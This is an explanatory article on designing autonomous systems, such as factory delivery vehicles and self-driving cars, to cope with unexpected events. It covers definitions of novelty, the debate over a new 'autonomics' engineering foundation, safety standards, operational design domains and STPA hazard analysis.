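# Designing autonomous systems to handle unexpected events

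## What an autonomous system is and what counts as an unexpected event

An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings, chooses among goals, plans its actions and adapts them with little or no human intervention. Self-driving cars, hospital delivery robots, drones, underwater vehicles and some software agents are at least partly autonomous. Many of them work where a mistake can injure people or cost a lot of money, and most work in places their designers don't control. Such a system will eventually encounter something that nobody considered during its design, such as a new kind of machine or an unusual combination of ordinary events.

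Older machines also encountered unexpected events, but a human operator usually stood by. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that once AI replaces the operator, developers can no longer count on a qualified person to respond safely to an unusual situation. Engineers therefore have to prepare the system for events they cannot list in advance. They restrict where it may operate, write down what it must and must not do, prove and test what they can, and give it a safe action to take when it cannot continue.

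### The delivery vehicle

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, argue that autonomous systems need a new engineering foundation. They illustrate their terms with an autonomous vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor and in the yard around it. The vehicle is the system, which is what a development team sets out to build, and it contains agents and objects. Agents are the parts the team designs, and they pursue goals that can change during operation. The vehicle may have a single agent for everything or separate ones for scheduling, route planning, driving and gripping. Objects are parts whose programmed behaviour the team does not change, such as the motor, the cameras, or a steering mechanism that takes the desired angle of the front wheels as its input.

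The vehicle's environment is everything outside it that it may interact with, including packages, factory machines, other vehicles and, above all, people, who are unpredictable and often have the authority to change what the vehicle does. Harel and his co-authors also describe an internal environment, which consists of the computer, batteries, operating system and communication equipment that the agents and objects share. An object can change its state for internal reasons, so an unexpected event can begin inside the vehicle, such as a camera fogging up, as well as in the yard.

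The line between agent and object is not sharp. A finished navigation module that the team buys and installs unchanged pursues goals like an agent, but the team did not build it. The paper raises this case in a footnote and leaves it open.

### Five functions

A thermostat senses and acts without human help, but few people would call it autonomous. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) explained why by comparing it with an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football robot and a self-driving car. The thermostat receives a number that needs no interpretation and switches between two modes at fixed temperatures. The chess robot has to extract the position from an image and choose a strategy, but the rules are fixed and it has only one opponent. The football robot has to interpret moving images and choose a strategy under time pressure. The car has to deal with a changing number of other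 road users and with traffic rules that are hard to state formally.

Such comparisons led to a list of five functions, which the 2020 paper calls perception, model update, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Suppose the delivery vehicle is carrying a package across the yard.

Perception interprets camera images, radar signals, sounds and messages, for example by identifying a yellow shape ahead as a forklift. Model update adds the forklift to a running model of the surroundings, recording that it is ten metres away and moving left at walking pace. Goal management then selects the goals that matter in this situation, which may conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a chemical plant wants the vehicle to pass a stop sign carefully when a delivery is very urgent, but the manufacturer, to limit its own liability, has programmed the vehicle to obey stop signs strictly.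 Planning turns the selected goals into commands for the brakes and steering. Self-adaptation uses learning and reasoning to change the goals or how the vehicle selects and plans for them. It can be brief, as when the vehicle finds a way round an unfamiliar obstacle by trial and error, or continue for the vehicle's whole working life.

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe the functions as a cycle. For safe driving, one pass may take about a tenth of a second, whereas a long-term goal such as reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of passes. They also rename two functions. Model update becomes "reflection", an older name used by Sifakis in 2018 and by Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) in the preprint of *Autonomics*. Self-adaptation becomes "knowledge management", which now adds new concepts as well as new goals. The system keeps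 these concepts, such as "car" or "pedestrian", in a repository with their typical properties. This addition matters for unexpected events because a vehicle that can only revise its plans would still lack a concept for a new kind of machine.

The definitions differ on how many of the five functions a system needs. Sifakis required at least one in 2018, while the 2020 definition requires all five, with little or no intervention from people or other systems. A car that perceives and plans well but never adapts would fail the 2020 definition. The 2018 paper also offers a more workable idea, which is to assess how much of each function the machine performs and how much a person does. Most existing products fall between fully manual and fully automated. The list of functions is a convention, though a popular one. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports wide agreement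 with it, but its own formal account of autonomous decisions has no notion of goals.

The newest version, Sifakis's *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), covers the system's own condition in more detail. It divides an agent's surroundings into the World and the Self and adds a module that monitors the Self. When the battery runs low, this module generates candidate goals (recharge at one station, recharge at another, replace the battery) and selects the best feasible one. The example is again a delivery robot in a factory. A sensor fault makes it leave packages in the wrong places, the staff and the other machines stop relying on it, and the robot responds by requesting a diagnostic check or offering test deliveries. Sifakis presents this as a theoretical model, and he thinks current AI components are far less reliable than it would require.

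### Two ways of being unexpected

In ordinary speech an event is unexpected if someone did not see it coming. Engineers need a definition that they can apply to a machine, and Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, offer one. It starts from an ontology, which is a catalogue of the kinds of things, events and states in some part of the world. An object, event or state that belongs to one of these kinds is unexpected for a given system in either of two cases:

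- (a) the system has no representation of that kind;
- (b) the system has such a representation but cannot effectively match the object, event or state to it at run time.

Their example is a large unknown object that blocks the vehicle's narrow route through the yard. It may be just an empty cardboard box or a windblown plastic bag. If the developers never gave the vehicle a concept of loose packaging, this is case (a), and better cameras will not help. If the vehicle has the concept "cardboard box", but this box is crushed, wet and half under a tarpaulin, it is case (b), and a second look from another angle might be enough to identify it.

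Other scenes from *Autonomics* show that case (b) can be awkward. In one, a worker drops a contact lens in the vehicle's path. The vehicle might have a concept of a contact lens and still fail to match anything to it, because its sensors register nothing. In another, the vehicle misclassifies one or both of two posts barely farther apart than its own width, but drives between them without damage. A wrong match is arguably also case (b), given the word "effectively", and it is worse because nothing in the vehicle's internal state indicates a problem. Marron and colleagues warn that a system that can record things only as members of known classes will tend to misclassify or discard whatever does not fit, and they suggest describing things by their properties first.

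The definition has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how finely the catalogue divides things into concepts. A vehicle with the single concept "obstacle" does, in a sense, have a representation of the plastic bag, and it will keep waiting behind it. Whether that counts as case (a) depends on whether the catalogue distinguishes bags from walls. Second, the definition doesn't account for combinations. The vehicle may correctly identify a puddle, a passer-by and a clear route, and still splash the passer-by, even though it had a representation of each item. Treating the combination as a state with its own concept would fix this, but nobody can write a catalogue with an entry for every combination that matters.

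A rival definition fits the puddle better. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON on AI in open-ended environments. The programme defined novel situations as those that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. The puddle violates the implicit assumption that a route free of obstacles is harmless to drive along. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls the programme's definition good but very broad. The idea also applies to software. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line, requires every proposed novelty to come with an explanation of which assumption it breaks and how an agent that does not adapt would fail. The assumption might be a clean starting state, an exact file format or an available tool.

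A broken assumption may do no harm. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) simulated a near-optimal agent that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent chose each push by predicting its result. The researchers changed gravity, pole length or push force without correcting the agent's predictions, and within reasonable ranges it kept the pole up just as well. It failed at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole over at once.

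### Unexpected for the system or for its designers

Marron's definition concerns only the system, not its designers. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) instead treats an event as unanticipated when nobody can predict it with any specificity during design. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose the designers discussed flooding in the yard but left it out as too rare. If a flood comes, the vehicle has no concept for it, even though the designers had foreseen it. In another example from *Autonomics*, a vehicle repeats the same path so precisely that it wears down the floor. The designers did not foresee the wear, but the vehicle has recognised every object and achieved every goal, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss the problem and someone would have to look at the floor to notice it.

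Designers can anticipate the form of many events without knowing when they will happen or how likely they are. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls these events "known unknowns". Examples include an actuator failing or a car emerging from behind something that hid it. Designers can give the vehicle a plan for such events.

Boult and colleagues define part of this mathematically. Let *w* be the state of the world and *x = P(w)* what the agent observes, where *P* stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The observation usually has fewer dimensions than the world, so some information is lost. A state counts as novel when its dissimilarity from everything the agent has encountered before exceeds a threshold, and one can measure this dissimilarity in the world or in the observations. The dropped contact lens is a novelty in the world that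 does not affect *x*, whereas a smear on the camera changes *x* without any change in the yard. The agent judges the situation to be novel only if its internal state falls in a set reserved for that purpose.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. They object to tying novelty to one agent's history because two agents with different pasts would then never face the same novelty and could not be compared fairly. Their definition suits someone designing a test for several vehicles. For a vehicle already at work in the yard, its own history is the right reference, because the question is whether that vehicle can cope with the object it meets.

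### Why some events will always be missed

Could a sufficiently careful team simply list everything? Marron and colleagues think not, and give five reasons.

New things appear after delivery. For example, the factory may buy a type of lifting machine that did not exist when the team finished its work. The manufacturer may not offer a relevant update, or the owner may not install it. Developers also deliberately leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on a nearby worker to free a stuck vehicle. A successful product spreads to places its developers never studied, where the yard may have snow, stray dogs or different habits about who gives way.

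The fourth reason is the number of combinations. Thirty yes-or-no conditions in the yard, such as whether the ground is wet and whether the gate is open, can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion. A simulator that checked one combination per second would need about 34 years, and real yards have far more than thirty conditions, many of which vary continuously. The fifth reason is that criminals and hostile states look for weaknesses that the developers did not prepare for, so a combination of conditions too rare to worry about becomes likely once somebody has a motive to arrange it.

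These five arguments differ in strength. Designers leave some events out to save money, which a larger budget could partly reverse. There are too many combinations for any team to test, but most are harmless, and a decent controller handles many that it never met in testing. New inventions and attacks are a stronger argument, because studying the yard today can't reveal a machine that doesn't exist yet. One sound argument is enough to conclude that something will be missed, but none of the five shows how often that will happen or how much damage it will do.

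*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly thirty reasons why an automated car may have to bring itself to a stop, and this later list partly agrees with the five reasons. One class covers what the design did not consider, and it includes foreseeable hazards that designers left out, combinations beyond imagination, and changed conditions that no update took into account. It also includes a case missing from the five reasons, in which designers considered the hazard but its size exceeds the values they assumed. For example, a vehicle may correctly classify rain that is heavier than its design allows for, but the designers' assumption about the amount of rain was wrong.

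Boult and colleagues argue that any method that generates novelties from defined worlds, states and transformations can produce only what those definitions allow, so it describes a closed world, however large. Molineaux and colleagues have built a formal language that can generate an unlimited number of altered environments for testing. The same argument applies to it, because those environments can still omit an event that a system meets in use.

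### Terms for requirements and checks

An assumption is a statement about the environment or a component on which a design or proof depends, for instance that nothing in the yard moves faster than 20 kilometres per hour. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification means checking that the system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does what its users and the people around it need, including needs they never stated. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". The vehicle that wears down the floor may pass verification if its specification does not mention floors, but it fails validation.

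A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013) specifies that these are worst-case conditions in the environment, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a method of hazard analysis. A delivery vehicle moving fast without a reliable view of its path is in a hazardous state even when the yard is empty. A team can identify that state and design against it without knowing what will block the view.

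## Deciding whether existing engineering practice is enough

Car and aircraft makers already look for hazardous states, write requirements to prevent them, and check the finished product against those requirements. Harel and colleagues argue that this practice will fail for future autonomous systems, even with more sensors, control logic and test cases. They want researchers and companies to build a common engineering foundation, which they call "autonomics". Other engineers would rather extend the existing safety standards, rely on data and road experience, or make better use of methods that universities already have.

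If existing engineering practice is enough, the team about to build the delivery vehicle can follow a published standard and hire people who have done so before. Otherwise, the team may follow the standard faithfully and still build a vehicle that is unsafe in the yard.

### The argument in outline

The proposers did not write their case as a list of premises. Taken together, the 2020 paper and the later one by Sifakis and Harel amount to roughly this:

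1. Future autonomous systems will pursue many conflicting goals, in unpredictable surroundings, among people who are neither their users nor their operators.
2. Nobody can specify in advance what such a system should do in every situation, and the usual development process depends on such a specification.
3. Nobody can list every hazard and design a countermeasure for each.
4. Existing methods of analysis cannot show that the whole system is safe in a rich environment.
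5. The systems will need machine-learned components, and engineers have no agreed way of combining these with hand-built ones.
6. Extensions of existing practice will not solve these problems.

Therefore, engineers need a new foundation.

An opponent can accept the first five premises, which describe difficulties, and still reject the sixth. We therefore need to ask whether each difficulty is real and whether engineers could extend existing practice to deal with it.

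### How different the new systems are

Much of the novelty comes from dealing with people. When the delivery vehicle hands over a fragile package, it has to detect whether the recipient has a firm hold, and the recipient has to know when the vehicle is about to let go. If emergency work blocks the usual route, a worker needs a quick and natural way to tell the vehicle to use the ramp behind another building. Autonomous cars have to deal with police officers' hand signals, badly marked diversions, and passengers who want to get out where there is no safe place to stop. Human drivers handle these routinely. Harel and his co-authors say they have in mind systems that will become common only many years from now.

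Today's successful systems mostly avoid these conditions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports on a 30-participant workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised in June 2024. The clearest successes it describes are in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit the surroundings, the tasks and the contact with people. Sifakis and Harel likewise see a large gap between a car that drives itself inside a mapped boundary and one that drives itself anywhere, because the boundary removes much of the unpredictability.

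The first premise is therefore convincing for a vehicle that must work anywhere, but much weaker for one that stays inside a factory. The delivery vehicle falls in between because it encounters weather, visitors and contractors in its yard.

### Requirements known from the start

Engineers usually develop safety-critical products using the V-model. On the left arm of the V, they break the product's requirements into requirements for subsystems and then for components. On the right arm, they check the components, then the subsystems, then the whole product. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends methods of this kind.

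Suppose the delivery vehicle must not hit anyone while travelling at 2 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it covers 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking. The camera system must therefore recognise a person from at least 2 metres away, or perhaps 3 with a margin. One group tests the brakes on a rig, another tests the camera system on images, and then the team drives the vehicle towards a dummy.

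Sifakis and Harel object that this process assumes engineers know the requirements at the start, can divide them among components, and can infer from correct components that the whole system is correct. The braking requirement fits these assumptions fairly well, but a requirement not to startle people does not, because it belongs to no single component and the team may think of it only after seeing the system startle someone. Conflicting goals are even harder to handle. Harel and colleagues doubt that stakeholders can prescribe what a system should do in each case where human and business risks conflict.

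Sifakis and Harel concede that the V-model's main assumption is unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because companies usually build these by modifying older systems and reusing parts. This weakens their argument. If engineers have built acceptably safe products even though the assumption was never quite true, its failure doesn't show that the V-model must fail for autonomous vehicles. Sifakis and Harel could reply that a human driver used to make up for the missing requirements. That is a good reply, but it means the problem is the driver's absence, and a team could still use the V-model for braking and another process for the situations a driver used to handle. They add that much of software engineering has moved to agile methods, in which code and design change along with the requirements. They consider the search for an equally flexible process with the rigour that critical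 systems need to be "entirely open".

### A countermeasure for each hazard

In conventional safety engineering, each type of hazard has its own means of detection, containment and recovery. If a wheel-speed sensor on the delivery vehicle fails, the software detects that the reading no longer matches the motor's speed, ignores that sensor and uses a spare. Sifakis and Harel accept this approach for electromechanical failures but consider these a small fraction of the risks. To show the scale of the problem, they cite a count of 176 types of hazard in nine categories for autonomous vehicles.

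A carmaker could design 176 countermeasures, but combinations are a bigger worry. The 176 types form 15,400 pairs and 893,200 triples, and a countermeasure for one hazard can create another, as when the vehicle stops for a pedestrian and a forklift behind it cannot stop in time. The figure is also odd evidence against established methods, because it comes from a 2017 study in which Asim Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, an existing method of hazard analysis, to develop an architecture for fully automated cars.

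One countermeasure can also cover many causes. The delivery vehicle doesn't need separate responses to an unknown machine, a plastic bag and a stray dog if it slows down whenever it cannot confirm that its path is clear. Sifakis and Harel favour a similar approach for hazards that are hard to predict, in which a trusted monitor checks a few essential properties and hands control to a simpler component if the main one violates them. They describe it as an extension of Simplex, an older architecture for fault-tolerant systems. So the argument about hazard lists is a valid objection to a process that treats every cause separately, but their own solution for these hazards extends existing practice.

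### Analysing the whole system

Components that are safe separately can still cause problems when combined. In an example from Sifakis and Harel, four vehicles reach a four-way stop, each obeys the right-of-way rule strictly, and all four wait for one another indefinitely. Sifakis and Harel consider it infeasible to prove the overall properties of a system whose agents move, join and leave, and change how they coordinate, which leaves simulation and testing.

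Testers of ordinary software can report what share of the code their tests executed. They can't calculate a comparable figure for a yard, because nobody has a full list of the situations that can occur there. Distance driven is a poor substitute, since a thousand kilometres on an empty road may include fewer relevant situations than an hour at a loading bay. A vehicle can also pass a test despite misclassifying what it sees, for example by driving safely between two posts that it has mistaken for something else, so the test equipment also has to report what the vehicle perceived.

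Engineers cannot prove a whole airliner correct, and Harel and colleagues admit that no method gives complete assurance even for current systems. But partial evidence gives less assurance for autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists as open questions how many tests are enough and how to combine proofs, simulations and physical experiments into one convincing argument. This independently supports the proposers' premise that existing practice is not enough. It also favours developing new methods over extending existing ones, because a standard cannot require a measure of situation coverage until someone devises one.

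### Combining hand-built and learned components

A programmer can write a rule that applies the brakes when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle and has less than a second to stop, and a reviewer can find that rule in the code and check it. If the team instead trains a network on examples of good and bad braking, the reviewer has no such rule to read, and it's unclear how to include the written requirement in the training. Harel and colleagues also note that a learned component is developed through data collection, training and retraining instead of design and coding, that it doesn't divide into parts with clear roles, and that it is less predictable at design time than existing certification standards expect.

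Hand-built and learned components can be combined in several ways. One can prepare the input for the other, each can handle different subproblems, hand-written rules can restrict what a learned component may do, or both can solve the whole problem and vote. Deciding which component to use is often hard. A hand-built controller might keep a car in its lane on a clean road, and a learned one might do better on sand, but the system then has to decide whether the road counts as sandy, and it can get that wrong.

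Sifakis and Harel suggest verifying the hand-built parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. For the delivery vehicle, this might prove that it always brakes in time for a person it has recognised, but the proof would not cover a person it failed to recognise. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that "correct" would presumably have to be defined in terms of probabilities.

Several techniques can now check stated properties of a trained network, and researchers compare their tools in a regular competition. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still describes getting from a verified network to a guarantee about the whole system as an open problem. Of the five difficulties, this one best supports the proposers' case, because the older standards offer so little to build on.

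### What autonomics would contain and what exists

Harel and colleagues picture autonomics as a public, evolving collection controlled by its community. It would contain recommended practices, pointers to tools, open-source examples and guidance on choosing between alternatives. For specification, it would include catalogues of the objects, properties and actions in a particular domain, with only as much detail as the system needs to make decisions. For analysis, it would include libraries of modelled environments, test equipment that reports the system's internal state, and measures of how much behaviour the tests have covered. For design, it would include architectures that combine hand-built and learned modules. Harel and colleagues leave insurance, the courts and ethics aside in the paper, but they say that ethical issues must be taken into account.

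The paper also advises against rewriting well-accepted principles of systems engineering at first, because people might dismiss such a project as an attempt to "boil the ocean". In its first years, autonomics would therefore probably look much like a large supplement to existing practice, which is less radical than the phrase "new foundation" suggests.

Existing work covers parts of the problem. In 2020, Marron and colleagues proposed several practices for handling unexpected events and expected the list to grow as autonomics developed. In 2022, Sifakis and Harel described a test architecture in which a scenario generator steers a simulator while a monitor checks every run against formal requirements. The most concrete result comes from Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024). In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they break traffic scenarios into simple ones and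 test the moment when a car stops being cautious and moves forward. They look for the most critical cases, chosen so that passing one implies passing the easier ones, which greatly reduces the number of tests. The method revealed major defects in four open autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators. *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of discovering hidden dependencies.

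Most of this work comes from the proposers and their collaborators, and none of it provides the shared collection they asked for. The wider field seems to lack one as well. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports a lack of standards and benchmarks. Its roadmap places common terminology and a curated set of benchmark cases within the next ten years. Languages for stating what a component assumes and guarantees come in the ten years after that.

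### Extending the standards

Safety engineers who prefer to extend existing standards can point out that past additions filled gaps without discarding earlier work. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 adds hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous product to provide a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppliers, assessors and regulators already know how to use such documents, but they would have to learn a new framework from scratch.

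The critics have not fully answered this position. Sifakis and Harel criticize ISO 26262 but cite neither of the other two standards. One complaint in the 2020 paper, that some authorities let manufacturers certify their own vehicles because standards are lacking, is also a reason to write better standards.

An existing safety process can handle a narrow autonomous function. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report, describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite positioning and may lose its signal. The engineers followed familiar steps. They carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, derived safety requirements and studied how one failure could lead to another. They then designed a function that makes the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure. The case still needs stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions,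 and returning home is much simpler than crossing a busy yard. The report also concludes that existing standards are a poor fit for systems that learn, adapt and work in open surroundings, and predicts that broad regulatory acceptance will take more than twenty years.

### Relying on data and road experience

Some developers of self-driving cars believe that nobody can write down how to drive. A network trained on enough driving learns regularities that no specification contains, including how cyclists weave and how drivers signal that they are giving way. A large fleet then encounters rare events that no team would have listed, and the developer retrains the network on them and updates every vehicle. If the resulting cars crash less often than human drivers, delaying their use until there is a complete theory would lead to more deaths.

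This position is strong because it treats unexpected events as a source of improvement. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that updates could correct a failure in all vehicles worldwide, but they worry that manufacturers will release updates without enough testing. After an update, kilometres driven with the old software also provide weaker statistical evidence about the new version.

Sifakis and Harel, who are critics of the approach, name Waymo and Nvidia as developers of systems based solely on machine learning, though the companies may not see their products that way. They object that nobody can explain how such a system decides, and they mention a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. People know that traffic lights don't hang in the sky, but a network may need training examples to learn this. More data would probably fix this mistake. It is harder to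 know whether developers would eventually run out of such mistakes to fix, and one example isn't enough to tell.

The amount of road experience needed depends on the safety standard. Sifakis and Harel cite the standard for aeroplanes, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of flight, which is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need more than eleven years to accumulate a billion hours. Showing that a fleet is as safe as human drivers would take much less time. Sifakis and Harel doubt that rigorous development will bring autonomous systems up to the aeroplane standard, and they suggest dividing the work between people and machines instead.

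### Using methods that already exist

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, many of the problems it discusses also arise in conventional systems, though they matter more when a system decides with little human oversight. The report separates problems that known academic techniques could already address, if engineers used them regularly, from those that still need research.

One of its cases applied known techniques to an existing robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that specifies timing precisely, proved some properties of the software and monitored others during operation. When they injected faults, the monitors detected them. The work also revealed requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The engineers did all this after others had built the system,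 so a company could do the same with an existing product. But a vehicle moving among people would need far more than the 20 requirements written for grasping an object.

The survey in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far practice lagged behind. It ran from April to June 2019, so its results describe past practice. Of 110 qualified respondents, 38 described 58 autonomous components. Developers had specified the requirements for 53% of these components in the same way as for ordinary ones, and they used natural language more than twice as often as formal notation. Only 12% of the components used machine learning, while 35% used explicit rules. Among the smaller number of respondents who answered questions about process, 38% had used agile methods and 19% had used the waterfall model, in which each stage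 follows the last. Only 24% said that their system had gone through certification.

For each of four tasks (monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting), at least half of the components surveyed worked with full autonomy. The researchers conclude that developers had successfully built safety-critical systems with substantial autonomy, and that existing software technology was adequate for fully autonomous tasks. This is only modest evidence against the need for a new foundation. Space projects made up 40% of the sample and cars 9%, and few components contained the learned parts that most worry those who propose a new foundation. The survey didn't cover how the finished systems coped with unexpected events. The questions about process also went to people who had used model-based software tools but had never worked on autonomy.

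Some of the answers support the proposers. Uncertain environments caused moderate or major difficulty for 57% of the components. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues had earlier studied a drone operating system with 26 components and 772 bugs, and found that autonomous components were significantly more prone to faults than the others. These components were evidently harder to build, but that alone doesn't mean they needed a different kind of engineering.

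### Evidence that would separate the positions

Serious incidents would provide the most useful evidence. For each one, investigators could ask whether a team that properly followed current standards and used well-known methods would have prevented it. If the answer is usually yes, the industry's main problem is that teams aren't adopting existing practice. If careful teams keep having incidents that their process gave them no way to foresee or contain, the case for a new engineering foundation becomes much stronger.

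If the data-driven position is right, new kinds of failure should become rarer as a fleet gains experience. A developer could publish the number of new failure types per million kilometres, with separate figures for places the fleet has just entered. If the count falls on familiar streets but jumps in every new city, that would suggest the network has learned those streets better than it has learned driving in general.

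Autonomics also needs a harder test. Li and colleagues showed that their method can find defects in open autopilots. The next step would be to apply it to a vehicle that has already passed an assessment under the newer standards, and see whether it finds dangerous behaviour that the assessors missed. Even if it did, that might not settle whether existing practice is enough, because a standards committee could adopt the method in its next edition and both sides would claim to have been right.

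The delivery vehicle's team can run a small version of the same comparison. It can record every unplanned stop, near miss and rescue of the vehicle by a person in the yard, then check whether its hazard analysis anticipated each event in the form it took and specified a response that worked. A few gaps in the first month are normal. If the share of uncovered events is still the same after a year of corrections, the team's process is not good enough for the yard, and the team should change the process or give the vehicle an easier job.

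## Setting operating limits and recording assumptions

Narrowing a vehicle's operating limits, the stated conditions under which it should work, makes its job easier. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD often includes a map. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* shows the area of Northern California where the robotaxi company Waymo may deploy its cars, including an extension that the state approved in November 2025. Such a map doesn't show how much rain a car may drive in, or why anyone thought the car would be safe in that area. Those reasons are assumptions, and an unexpected event often causes harm by making one of them false.

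### From limits to responses

A team can work in four steps:

1. State the limits so that someone can check them. "Good weather" is too vague, but anyone with a ruler can check "no standing water deeper than 2 centimetres on the route".
2. List the assumptions behind each limit, with numbers where possible.
3. Look for hazards, both inside the limits, where an assumption may be false, and at the edge, where the vehicle may leave them in the middle of a trip.
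4. Decide what the vehicle does when conditions cross a limit, and who or what will notice.

The team will go round more than once, because a newly found hazard usually exposes an assumption that nobody had listed.

The delivery vehicle's braking requirement assumes that a person stands still. The vehicle needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so recognising a stationary person from 3 metres away leaves a margin of 1 metre. But stopping takes 1.5 seconds, and someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time. The camera system therefore needs to recognise people from at least 4.25 metres away.

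Suppose the team raises the requirement to 5 metres. If the brakes slow the vehicle at *a* m/s², the distance needed is 1.75 + 5/*a* metres. This gives the 4.25 metres above when *a* = 2, and 6.75 metres when *a* = 1, on a slippery surface. The brakes must achieve at least 1.54 m/s² to keep the distance within 5 metres, and the team rounds this up to 1.6 m/s². The limit on the surface depends on how far the cameras can see and how fast people walk.

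### One page of the record

The team can record these results in a table with one row per condition. The figures here are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its own.

| Condition | Limit | Assumption behind it | Observation at run time | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Paved, no ice, no water deeper than 2 cm | Brakes slow the vehicle by at least 1.6 m/s every second | Motion sensor measures every braking; yard thermometer warns of frost | Below 1.6, drive at 1 m/s; below 0.6, stop and call the supervisor |
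| Light | At least 20 lux, no low sun in the cameras | Cameras recognise a person from 5 m | Light sensor; cameras must also recognise life-size figures painted on walls 5 m from the route | Stop and ask for someone to walk alongside |
| People present | Staff and escorted visitors, on foot | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | Tracked speed of each person; gate log for visitor groups | Stop until the person has passed; suspend deliveries during a school visit |
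| Radio link | Supervisor's stop command arrives within 1 second | Someone can always stop the vehicle from outside | Yard office sends a signal five times a second | After five missed signals, drive at 1 m/s to the nearest marked bay and wait |

The fourth column is usually the hardest to fill in. A light sensor measures brightness, but the design depends on the camera recognizing people, and low sun can blind a camera even when the yard is very bright. The painted figures test recognition directly, but only for someone standing upright. The brakes reveal ice only when the vehicle is already on it, so the row also includes a thermometer. A run-time monitor can make all these comparisons during operation, but only if the team has installed something for it to observe.

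The response to a lost radio link is a compromise. Stopping at once would be simplest, but the vehicle might then block the fire route. Other machines need different responses. For example, the mine-inspection drone in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* flies home because its limited battery won't let it hover until someone restores the signal.

### Analysing one command with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for the third step. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT based it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control as well as broken parts. The driving agent's command to brake is one example of a control action.

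The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to someone in the yard, and the hazards that could lead to them. For example, the vehicle could be moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person, or it could be stopped on the fire route.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The supervisor commands the driving agent by radio, the agent commands the brakes, and the cameras and wheel sensors send back data. The agent brakes based on its model of the yard, even when that model is wrong.

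The analysts then ask how the command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers:

- The agent does not brake, although a person is within stopping distance.
- It brakes when braking is dangerous, for example hard and with a forklift close behind.
- It brakes too late, when the person is already closer than 4.25 metres.
- It releases the brakes too soon, while a worker is still bending down in front of the vehicle.

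Finally, they look for ways each of these could happen. In the case of the bending worker, the cameras may lose sight of her, so the agent deletes her from its model and treats the path as clear, even though every component has worked as designed. The team can then add a requirement, such as keeping a person in the model until the cameras have seen her leave, or record a new assumption. The analysts also look for cases where the agent gives the right command but the vehicle doesn't carry it out, perhaps because the brakes are wet.

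STPA is good at making people consider that braking could be dangerous, which a list of component failures would probably miss. But the analysts had to think of the forklift and the bending worker themselves. If none of them has watched a forklift follow the vehicle, they may leave the second answer blank.

### Known and unknown situations in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when a vehicle's functions work as designed. To organise the search for these hazards, the standard divides situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

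| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Crossing the dry yard in daylight | Driving into low sun that blinds the cameras |
| **Unknown** | A surprise that the vehicle would handle anyway, such as loose balloons | A surprise that would end in harm, such as a mirrored sheet that the cameras take for open ground |

(The examples in the bottom row stop being unknown once somebody has written them down.)

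The developers are supposed to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas. For a known unsafe situation, they can improve the sensors, change the vehicle's behaviour or exclude the situation from the operating limits. They have to search for unknown ones using analysis, simulation and driving. Each dangerous situation they find moves from unknown to known, so successful searching makes the known unsafe area larger at first. If managers treat that growth as bad news, developers will search less. The work ends when the remaining risk, which need not be zero, meets a criterion that the developers set beforehand.

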